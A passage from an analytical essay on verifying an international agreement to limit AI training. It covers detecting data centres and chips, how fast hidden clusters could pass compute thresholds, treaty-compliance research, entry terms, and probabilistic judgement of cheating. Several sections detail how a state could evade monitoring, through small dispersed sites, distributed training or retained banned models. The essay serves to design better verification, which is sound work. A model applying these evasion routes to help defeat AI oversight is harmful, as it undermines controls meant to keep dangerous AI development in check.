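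If China joined an agreement, its government could declare the smuggled chips, though it may not know where all of them are. Inspectors would have to compare the chips delivered to every large owner with the chips on site, as Bloomberg did for Megaspeed.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

Inspectors could also search for data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch maps American sites from satellite images, building permits and other local documents. This works well for big commercial projects, which leave a paper trail. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how well it would work for smaller sites and for owners who did not want to be found.

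An AI data centre is easiest to recognise by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building would look unusual to an analyst. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

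Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, that sites of 1,000 are much harder to find, and that sites of 100 have no distinctive outward sign. Electricity records also make large sites easier to find than small ones. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but a steady load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out among those of millions of ordinary businesses. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a cheating government could block.

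The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes from a single test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail. Nor does finding every large site show how many ordinary factories the program would wrongly flag, which inspectors searching a whole country would also have to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

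A state that wants to hide a site can choose the building and its power supply and close the airspace above. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They treat this estimate as the least certain part of their analysis. The Syrian reactor gives some reason to take the estimate seriously, since American analysts could not identify the reactor from satellite images alone. Newer chips will make the search harder, because the same computing capacity will fit into a smaller building.

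### How quickly hidden chips could pass a threshold

A thousand H100-equivalents running at 40% of full speed perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. They would take about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes and limits, and gives the power each site would draw if it used H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
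|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Other proposals set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ban above 10^25 FLOP in a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and bans above 10^27 in Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. A cheating state would need nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents to exceed 10^27 FLOP within a year, and these would be hard to conceal on one site. It could exceed 10^24 FLOP within a month with only a thousand, in a building that could look like a supermarket from above.

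A higher limit is easier to enforce, but partly because it forbids less. Existing models already exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and anyone could download both in 2025. A member that secretly trained a model just above the limit would have broken the agreement's central rule but might have gained very little. To get well ahead of freely available models, it would need a much larger run. A run of 10^26 FLOP, for instance, would occupy 10,000 H100-equivalents for 289 days, giving inspectors more time and a site large enough to find if its owner is careless.

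The two proposals with the highest training limits also regulate how fast a cluster may compute. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for clusters that reach 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100-equivalents, and *Keep the Future Human* sets its threshold ten times higher. The draft agreement requires monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents. Satellites could not reliably find sites this small. The limits would still help if an inspector or informant found one, because an unregistered cluster would be a violation whatever it was computing.

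A state could also divide its chips among many small sites and train one model across all of them over the internet. The draft agreement already forbade this, but the owner of any one site could have denied that it was part of a larger network. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports a simulation of such networks by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whose colleagues wrote the agreement. The simulation led the institute to add a second limit, on the amount of fast memory an unregistered cluster may have. The new limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model this way and require five times as many sites.

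MIRI thinks that a network of AI chips spread across tens of thousands of sites would be very hard to keep secret, because technicians would have to visit the sites and some of them would talk. This is a good argument that a company or a criminal group couldn't hide one, but it is weaker for a government. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for 17 years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, partly by keeping most of the staff ignorant of the programme's purpose. Technicians who replace faulty chips wouldn't need to know what the chips compute either.

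### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Because small sites are hard to see, inspectors would have to rely mostly on tracking the chips. For new chips this looks feasible. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten add that governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed.

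A state would probably find it difficult to hide a project inside a declared data centre. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check that its owner had described it truthfully. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off. However, several of these techniques are still unfinished.

The main weakness is the stock of chips that already exists when an agreement begins. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A government could exceed this bound by also taking chips from known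 owners. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, so most of them have not been matched to a confirmed building.

If inspectors can track every new chip, a member's hidden stock cannot grow after the agreement starts, and it will shrink as chips wear out. A state that means to cheat should therefore put chips aside before it signs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that governments expecting a ban might do this. Barnett, who also helped to write the draft agreement, points out that states may have many AI chips in military data centres that they will not want to open. An honest American or Chinese government might refuse access for the same reasons as a dishonest one. The United States and the Soviet Union overcame similar reluctance when they accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

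### Estimates of a hidden stock

*Plan A* estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent effort to hide compute a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a writer who contributed to the plan, says that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the visibility of large data centres, and applies this figure to both.

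How many chips these percentages represent depends heavily on when the deal begins. Epoch's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 0.1% to 1.4% of that is 22,000 to 310,000. In the plan's scenario, the world has about 200 million by the start of 2029, so the same shares would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The covert Chinese project in that scenario has about 500,000.

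A researcher on the team behind the draft agreement guesses that chips equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring worldwide. This figure is personal and does not come from a model. The researcher expects it to fall over time as hidden chips fail.

The smuggling record offers a rough check on these figures. If 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China and published cases account for about 300,000 of them, about 360,000 are missing from the public record. That is about 1.6% of the world's stock, slightly above the top of Plan A's range. The comparison is imperfect, because smugglers were evading weak controls, whereas under Plan A both governments would audit factories and sales. But most smugglers were private traders, and a government could do more to protect its own operation. An agreement's designers should therefore plan for a hidden stock near the top of the published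 ranges.

Running at 40% of full speed, 500,000 H100-equivalents would pass even the 10^27 FLOP limit in about 58 days. But on one site they would draw around 500 megawatts, as much as a small city, and somebody would notice. To hide them, their owner would have to spread them over many sites, which would make a single large training run slower and more awkward. Spreading them out would interfere less with research, since many small experiments can run separately.

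### Would a hidden project stay far behind?

*Introducing Plan A* accepts that some chips will stay hidden but argues that turning them into a decisive lead would take too long. It puts the time at more than a decade for a state that hides 1.5% of its compute. In the plan's scenario, the hidden project has 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million worldwide, about half of which are doing AI research. The paper treats compute as a main driver of progress, so it predicts that a project with so little of it would move very slowly.

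Readers of Plan A have objected that its pause begins only about a year before an open race would have produced superintelligence, and have asked why a covert project should need more than ten years to get there. The answer depends on how much compute speeds up progress. According to Forethought, Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute would make a runaway improvement of AI by AI about five times as fast. A project with a hundredth of a leading company's compute would then be 25 times slower. Nobody knows how long the leader would need, but if it needed a year, the hidden project would need 25 years, and if it needed a month, the hidden project would need only about two years.

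The argument that a covert project would stay behind legitimate ones is much weaker under a halt than under a managed advance. Forethought estimates that under Plan A the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a fixed hidden stock would soon be negligible. The draft agreement would hold everyone else at 10^24 FLOP, so a covert project could pull ahead with far fewer chips.

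### Falling compute needs

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but estimates of how fast vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2- to 6-fold improvement a year, and Barnett gives estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10-fold, within a range of 2 to 400, but described its method as quite unreliable.

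Even low estimates of how fast compute requirements fall matter over the life of an agreement. Suppose a model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model of the same ability would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand hidden H100-equivalents, which would need 79 years to train it today, could then do so in four months. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, they could do so in 29 days after three years.

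Scher and colleagues point out that the minimum size of cluster that inspectors monitor would have to fall at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, a threefold annual fall would bring it below a single H100 within three years. Inspectors would then be looking for individual chips, and eventually for gaming computers. *Introducing Plan A* similarly argues that once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous system, agreements between states that do not trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

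There is some evidence that a small project would benefit less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with the scale of training. These were the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers gained more from these changes as they used more compute. This is reassuring about a hidden cluster of a thousand chips, although part of the evidence is extrapolated, but less so about a stock of 500,000, since Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

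A covert project could also copy other people's methods, especially under Plan A, which would make research public. Plan A is therefore designed to get most of its progress from extra chips, which a covert project cannot copy. Forethought worries that so many chips would make it more dangerous if the deal collapsed, and leans towards holding the number of chips steady and improving software slowly instead. It concedes that the improvements would probably leak to covert projects, so it suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale or run badly on hardware other than the legitimate projects' own.

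### Watching researchers, and research without them

The draft agreement would restrict research that makes AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers among them and watch for those who disappear from public work. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

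The researcher who guessed at the number of hidden chips thinks that the essential group may be smaller still, and that progress in methods might fall to a third of its present rate if the top 500 people stopped. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit well-known researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But monitoring chips would not be enough to detect their work, because researchers developed and tested about two thirds of a sample of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s. A state that refuses to open its military data centres will probably also refuse to open its classified research programmes, whether or not it is hiding anything in them.

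These controls assume that people do the research. If AI systems can do it, a government needs far fewer experts, and interviews with them reveal far less. Barnett notes that AI companies are already racing to automate their own research, so the controls may be out of date before any agreement takes effect.

A cheating state might not have to train a new AI model. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training leaves many copies on many machines, and Barnett says that proving every copy has been deleted is an unsolved problem. If a member kept a banned model that was good at AI research, it could use its hidden chips to look for better training methods, with no large training run to detect. Inspectors would then have to monitor how members use AI as well as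 how they train it, on clusters far too small to show up in satellite images. Both Barnett and Scher and colleagues therefore want limits in place before anyone trains such a model.

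## What membership buys, and how entry terms change who joins

Iraq, North Korea and Syria are well known because they cheated, so their cases can't show how often states join treaties they mean to break. Among political scientists who compare many states, some think treaties mostly attract states that would have complied anyway, and others think joining changes what a government does. A smaller group argues that certain governments join because they do not mean to comply. The designers of an AI agreement need to know who is right, because terms of entry keep cheats out only if they are harder on a cheat than on an honest state.

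### Whether treaties select their members or change them

By the early 1990s many scholars had concluded that states usually keep their agreements without the threat of punishment. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration and economic or social upheaval, and recommended talks, aid and greater transparency. Their account fits states that join in good faith, but it does not explain why Soviet leaders expanded a weapons programme months before signing a ban on it.

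Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) argues that high compliance proves little if states choose treaties that require little of them. It calls a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it, and argues that deeper treaties need heavier punishment for violations. In its model of a trade deal, both sides start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

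Downs and colleagues base their argument on a review of treaties, mainly US arms control agreements made since 1945. Many of these were shallow. The SALT II agreement with the Soviet Union, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members cheated deliberately. An Italian cruiser and a Japanese cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship *Yamato*, which weighed almost twice what Japan had announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed.

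The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race are the main difficulty for the argument that deep treaties need enforcement, because they made deep cuts without providing for it. Downs and colleagues suggest that the cuts were less deep than they looked, because the Soviet political system had changed. That is plausible, but a defender of the theory could say something similar about any deep treaty that held. Still, a halt to AI development would be deeper than almost any treaty in their review, so the good record of shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with a halt.

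The best statistical evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used yearly records for up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Members that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for other members. Beth Simmons had earlier studied the same data and found that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, even after allowing for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth.

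Von Stein suspected that signatories also differed in ways nobody had measured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Much of the change came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the years just before signing. She used a statistical model of who signs to estimate the unmeasured differences. By her estimate, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them and had almost no effect after that.

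Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that the model's estimates were unreliable because one of its variables almost perfectly predicted who had signed. They also found that most of the drop from 27 to 13 points came from other choices, such as how to allow for the time since the last restriction. They paired 42 to 47 signatories with very similar countries that had not signed. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43. The weakness of this method is that it matches countries only on what researchers can measure, and political will is hard to measure.

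Simmons and Hopkins are right that a treaty can attract governments that mean to comply and then make it harder for them to stop. Their interval is wide, so the size of the second effect is very uncertain, and the effect may not last. Warren and co-authors later found that whether a country complied with Article VIII depended partly on changes in the governing party's politics, which strict entry terms cannot prevent.

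These figures do not apply directly to secret weapons work, because traders notice when a government blocks payments, but a hidden programme looks like compliance until somebody finds it. For example, a researcher counting violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1990 would have listed Iraq as compliant.

### Why governments that torture join a ban on torture

The UN Convention Against Torture, which took effect in 1987, seems to attract dictatorships that torture more than those that don't. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, compared how often dictatorships ratified it between 1985 and 1996, using ratings of torture that researchers had drawn from human rights reports. On one set of ratings, dictatorships that did not torture never ratified. Those that tortured occasionally ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year, and those that tortured frequently at 5.8%.

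Vreeland's explanation is that dictatorships with several legal parties have more open dissent, and so more torture, than those where people are too afraid to protest. The parties also press for concessions, and the government gives up little by signing a weakly enforced treaty. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet legalised parties and signed the UN Convention Against Torture in 1987, then ratified it the following year.

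In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue that dictators sign to frighten opponents. The convention exposes former officials to prosecution abroad, so a ruler who signs it and keeps torturing shows that he expects to stay in power. Among 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, those that signed scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on torture than those that never did, and they stayed in power longer. Hollyer and Rosendorff doubt that rulers sign to satisfy the opposition. They ask why an opposition would want a treaty that does not bind the government, and they find that controlling for opposition parties hardly shrinks the estimated link between torture and signing.

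This theory holds only if dictators feared foreign courts. Few had much reason to before British police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998, two years after the data end. Vreeland's account assumes less about the dictators, so it is somewhat easier to believe, though neither study rules out the other. Foreign rewards are a less likely motive. The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, relays a point from Simmons and others that there is no evidence that authoritarian states get any for signing human rights treaties.

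Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory explains little about arms control, because the dictator in it wants his opponents to disbelieve his promise, whereas a government with a covert weapons programme wants other states to believe its promise. The terms of the Convention Against Torture are more instructive. A state can ratify the convention without any check on its prisons, and the convention's committee can consider complaints only against states that have accepted two optional articles. Many more dictatorships ratify the convention than accept those articles. The IMF, by contrast, usually urges a member to accept Article VIII only after the member has removed its restrictions. Von Stein thinks this is why so few unsuitable governments accept the article.

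### Whether nuclear aid attracts or creates weapons programmes

Technology should tempt an insincere member more than any other benefit, because it can directly help a covert programme. Brown and Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which supports peaceful uses of nuclear science, were more likely to pursue weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between governments from 1950 to 2000. He found that recipients of this aid were also more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats.

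Both findings could have the causation backwards, since a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for help with uranium. Suppliers should screen applicants if weapons-seekers are the ones asking for aid, but they should withhold the most sensitive technology from everyone if the aid itself tempts honest members to seek weapons. The two explanations are hard to separate statistically, and both may be true.

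Other researchers doubt that civilian programmes spread weapons much. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a power programme gives a country technical help towards a weapon, but that other forces offset this help, largely because governments that feared proliferation acted to prevent it. For example, a country with power reactors attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose from sanctions. If so, the link between nuclear power and weapons is weak partly because suppliers attach conditions, and dropping those conditions because the link is weak would be a mistake.

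Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation often hampers a developing country's ability to build weapons, because badly run governments waste the aid and the scientists it trains may leave for better jobs abroad. His main case is Yugoslavia, and one case is not enough to establish how common this is. The argument also applies less to AI chips, because a government can rent or run them with far fewer specialists than a weapons programme needs.

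### Libya

Libya fits parts of both accounts. King Idris's government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and Muammar Gaddafi overthrew him the next year. Gaddafi reportedly tried to buy a nuclear bomb from China in 1970. Unlike Iran's present rulers, he committed his country to the treaty himself, by ratifying it in 1975, and he probably did not intend to comply.

Membership helped Libya get a Soviet research reactor, which started up at Tajoura, near Tripoli, in 1981 under IAEA safeguards. Libyan scientists secretly used the reactor to make a tiny amount of plutonium, but this brought the country no closer to a bomb. Libya's serious effort relied on the black market. From 1997 it bought centrifuges and uranium from A. Q. Khan's network, ordered parts for 10,000 more machines, and received drawings of a nuclear weapon, but it never had a working enrichment plant.

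In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States. On 19 December Gaddafi announced that he would give up Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft flew the most sensitive equipment to the United States in January 2004, and the United States eased its sanctions in steps over the following months as dismantling continued. This is one of the few cases in which governments gave benefits to a former cheat in stages as they checked what it had given up.

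The checks worked better for Libya's nuclear programme than for its chemical one. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard gas, but after Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government found mustard gas shells that he had not declared.

### Benefits on signature or after checks

In the payoff model, the timing of benefits affects whether a state gains by joining and cheating. If it receives all the benefits on joining and has a 0.3 chance of being detected, it gets 5.5, compared with 5 for staying out. If the agreement instead withholds half the benefits until inspectors confirm that the new member is complying, a cheat that never passes this check gets 2 + 6 − 4.5, or 3.5, and would do better to stay out.

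But the check will miss some cheats. In the earlier example, inspectors found a hidden site with probability 0.6, and hesitant governments then reduced the chance of a penalty to about 0.3. If the treaty lets inspectors withhold benefits without a vote, the chance that a cheat is denied them can stay at 0.6. The table assumes that honest members always pass the check and do not mind the wait.

| Terms of entry, with p = 0.3 | Join and comply | Join and cheat |
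|---|---|---|
| All benefits on joining | 4 | 5.5 |
| Half withheld, no cheat passes | 4 | 3.5 |
| Half withheld, 40% of cheats pass | 4 | 4.3 |
| All withheld, 40% of cheats pass | 4 | 3.1 |

If staying out is worth 5 and complying is worth 4, withholding benefits keeps the cheat out in this example but never produces an honest member. If export controls lower the value of staying out to 3, the state complies under the second and fourth sets of terms, though under the original terms it would have joined and cheated. Pressure on outsiders and delayed benefits therefore work much better together than either does alone.

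Withholding benefits until inspectors confirm compliance hurts honest members too. If inspectors wrongly fail 10% of them and the agreement withholds all benefits, the average payoff from complying falls to 3.6. Waiting lowers it further. In South Africa, inspectors took almost two years to satisfy themselves about the uranium, even with good records. An agreement could reduce these losses by releasing benefits in small steps, each tied to a check that inspectors can finish in a few months.

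### Audits at entry and conditions on supply

A state normally joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty before declaring its nuclear material, which let North Korea put off inspections for years. With a baseline audit, inspectors would instead compare a state's declaration with its sites and purchase records before the state became a full member.

Such an audit can find only what already exists. It might have found something in the Soviet Union in 1975, in North Korea in 1985 or among Syria's chemical weapons in 2013. It would have found no weapons programme in Iraq or Syria in 1969, in Iran in 1970, or probably in Libya in 1975. The audit would be more valuable for AI, because most of the danger lies in chips a state has put aside before signing. But inspectors would have to trace purchases made years before entry, and a state that expects an audit will buy through intermediaries.

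Suppliers can also set their own conditions. The Soviet Union apparently asked North Korea only for a signature, which was easy to give. Since 1992 the main nuclear exporters have asked most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States has gone further with what *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) calls a "Gold Standard" agreement. The United Arab Emirates accepted one in 2009 and gave up the right to enrich uranium or extract plutonium on its territory. Vietnam's 2014 agreement included no such binding promise. Buyers can often find another supplier, so strict conditions hold only if the main suppliers agree on them. Agreement should be easier for advanced AI chips, which very few companies can make, as long as the governments that control those companies cooperate.

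### Cloud access instead of chips

A benefit is safer if the supplier can take it back. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, but only if the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them. They are more optimistic about projects in which states pool their computing for a common purpose, because every member can usually see how the project uses it.

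The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that countries joining its agreement get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses, while outsiders get no advanced chips. A country that trains a medical model on a foreign cluster gets much of what it would get from owning the chips. If inspectors catch it cheating, the coalition can close its account the same day, whereas chips in its own warehouse would keep working for years. In the payoff model, losing benefits worth 3 that the coalition can withdraw raises the penalty L from 15 to 18. Cheating then yields 4.6 instead of 5.5, and complying becomes the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 33%, down from 40%.

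A coalition that offers its members cloud access can later cut a member off, but it cannot take back knowledge or a model the member has copied. Honest members also have to trust that suppliers will not cut them off over an unrelated dispute. Iran lost its sanctions relief in 2018 while it was complying with the nuclear deal. Having an independent body manage the clusters, with published grounds for closing an account, would reduce this risk. Even so, the offer would appeal most to countries with few chips of their own, which are also the least able to run a large covert programme.

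### What strict terms cost

Strict entry terms are most likely to keep out the states that worry the other members most. A state that joins a treaty and cheats has at least given inspectors some rights. The IAEA could take samples in North Korea only because North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention insincerely, apparently lost most of its chemical stockpile as a result. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons without breaking it.

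How much a country outside the agreement matters depends on what it owns. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling the chip supply could survive without full membership, because outsiders could not replace their hardware when it wore out. This argument is convincing for a country with a few thousand chips, but not for the United States or China, since either could continue alone and give the other a reason to leave.

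A better arrangement would let states join easily but make the benefits depend on inspections. A state would accept inspections on the day it signed, and would get chips, cloud access and trade only as inspectors completed their checks. The agreement should also make leaving slow. MIRI's proposal sets a 12-month withdrawal period, during which the departing member must help disable its large clusters, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. A state that has decided to race to build advanced AI will probably refuse to help, but its refusal would at least give the other members early warning.

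These terms would work differently for the two founders, the United States and China. There would be no existing members to audit them before they joined, and apart from chips and chipmaking materials, neither could withhold much that the other needs. They would have to open comparable sites to each other at the same time and relax trade restrictions step by step. China would gain more from that trade, and the United States would have more to open to inspection because it has far more chips.

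## Signs that separate insincere members from good-faith ones

Entry terms will never keep out every insincere state, so members will sometimes have to judge whether a state that has already joined is acting in good faith. In the treaty cases, three signs deserve substantial weight: a measurement at the member's own sites that contradicts its declaration, testimony from insiders that outsiders can check, and a refusal to let inspectors into a particular place even after they have offered to protect its secrets. Compliant states have also changed their declarations, scrubbed buildings and made odd purchases, so these signs deserve less weight even though they can look just as bad.

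### Eight signs in six countries

The last two columns of the table cover South Africa before it admitted to having once had bombs, and Iraq just before the 2003 invasion. Neither state then had the weapons others suspected it of hiding. Iraq also appears as a cheat, for the years up to 1995. A dash means the sign played no clear part in the public case.

| Sign | Soviet Union | Iraq to 1995 | North Korea | Syria | Iran | South Africa, 1991–93 | Iraq, 2003 |
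|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late or shifting declarations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Refused access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Until late 2002 |
| Sites cleaned or razed | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 1991 |
| Purchases that do not fit declared needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Apparently |
| Missing specialists | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
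| Measurements that contradict a declaration | – | Not before 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within the margin of error | No |
| Defectors or other inside sources | Yes | Yes | – | Copied files | Exiles, stolen files | – | Yes, but false |
| A motive that membership did not remove | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Cleaning a site shows that a state is hiding something, but it may be hiding a programme it has already ended. Iraq and South Africa both scrubbed buildings to remove traces of uranium, but Iraq was hiding a programme it was obliged to reveal, while South Africa had given its programme up. Most members of a treaty have never had such a programme, so finding a scrubbed building in one of them would still be striking. Members of an AI agreement may look more like South Africa, because the leading countries would join after years of secret AI work.

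An odd purchase is informative only after someone has checked whether it had an innocent use. Iraq's surplus of bacterial growth medium had none, but its aluminium tubes had one in the rocket programme. The Soviet biological weapons programme bought little abroad. Smithson writes that the trade ministry covertly purchased equipment and animals for it and that the KGB collected exotic germs. Foreigners would have struggled to notice this activity.

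Of the six states, only the Soviet Union clearly showed the sign of missing specialists. Its weapons scientists lived in closed cities left off maps, and only a handful could travel abroad. But such secrecy was normal there, so an absent biologist was weak evidence of anything in particular. In Syria, the clue was instead the unexpected appearance of a specialist, the head of North Korea's fuel plant, in a photograph with Syria's nuclear chief.

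Inside sources have given both the best and the worst evidence. The British could question Pasechnik, who had run a Soviet weapons institute, at length, but the Americans could not question Curveball, who made up a story about mobile germ laboratories in Iraq. In a police state, a lack of defectors is only weak evidence of compliance. According to Smithson, Soviet scientists who objected to the weapons work had no newspaper, court or politician to turn to.

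Measurements are the best way to tell insincere members from good-faith ones. Samples from North Korea's glove boxes, enriched uranium particles at Iran's Kalaye workshop and traces of nerve agent in Syria all contradicted what the governments had declared. South Africa's apparent shortfall of nuclear material was well within the margin of error. But a measurement can show that a declaration is false without showing why. For example, most of Iran's highly enriched particles had probably arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan.

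All five cheats refused inspectors access at some point, but so did Iraq in 1998, after the United States had said that complying on weapons would not be enough to end sanctions. A refusal is stronger evidence of bad faith when the state would gain by agreeing and inspectors have offered to limit what they see. Both were true when North Korea refused access to its waste sites.

The table has only two compliant cases, and both became well known because they looked guilty. It can show that a sign is not proof of insincerity, but it can't be used to estimate likelihood ratios, so the ratios below are invented.

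### From a sign to a probability

To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability, an analyst also needs a base rate, the share of comparable states that cheat, to use as the prior probability. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 states, 100 cheat. A certain sign appears in 40% of the cheats and 2% of the honest states, so its likelihood ratio is 20. That means 40 cheats and 18 honest states show the sign, and a state that shows it has a 69% chance (40 out of 58) of being a cheat. An analyst who ignored the base rate might say 95%, which would be right only if half of all states cheated.

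The calculation is quicker with odds. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 9, which is again 69%.

Further evidence multiplies the odds by its full likelihood ratio only if it is independent of the earlier evidence. Suppose two informants each supply a report with a ratio of 5. If neither depends on the other, the combined ratio is 25 and the probability rises from 10% to 74%. If both are repeating what one man told them, the combined ratio is still 5 and the probability rises only to 36%. It is also common for reports to be partly independent. If the second informant saw some things himself but also talked to the first, his report might have a ratio of only 2, which would make the combined ratio 10 and the probability 53%.

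The Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball. They all depended on whether he was telling the truth, which further reports from him did nothing to settle. An analyst who wrongly treated 100 such reports as independent, and gave each a likelihood ratio of just 1.1, would get a combined ratio of nearly 14,000, enough to turn a suspicion of 10% into near certainty.

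Agencies can also rely on the same source without this being obvious. The US Department of Energy agreed with the CIA about Iraq's nuclear programme partly because of the Niger reports, so counting its agreement as a separate opinion would have exaggerated the evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to searches that find nothing. If inspectors have a 60% chance of finding a hidden site where one exists, a cheat passes the search 40% of the time and an honest state always passes. One clean search then lowers the probability that a state is cheating from 69% to 47%, and three lower it to 12%. The figure for three searches too assumes that the results are independent. If a cheat has a hiding place that defeats the inspectors' methods, it will pass all three searches for the same reason, so the second and third should lower the probability very little.

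### Choosing the prior when only the caught are known

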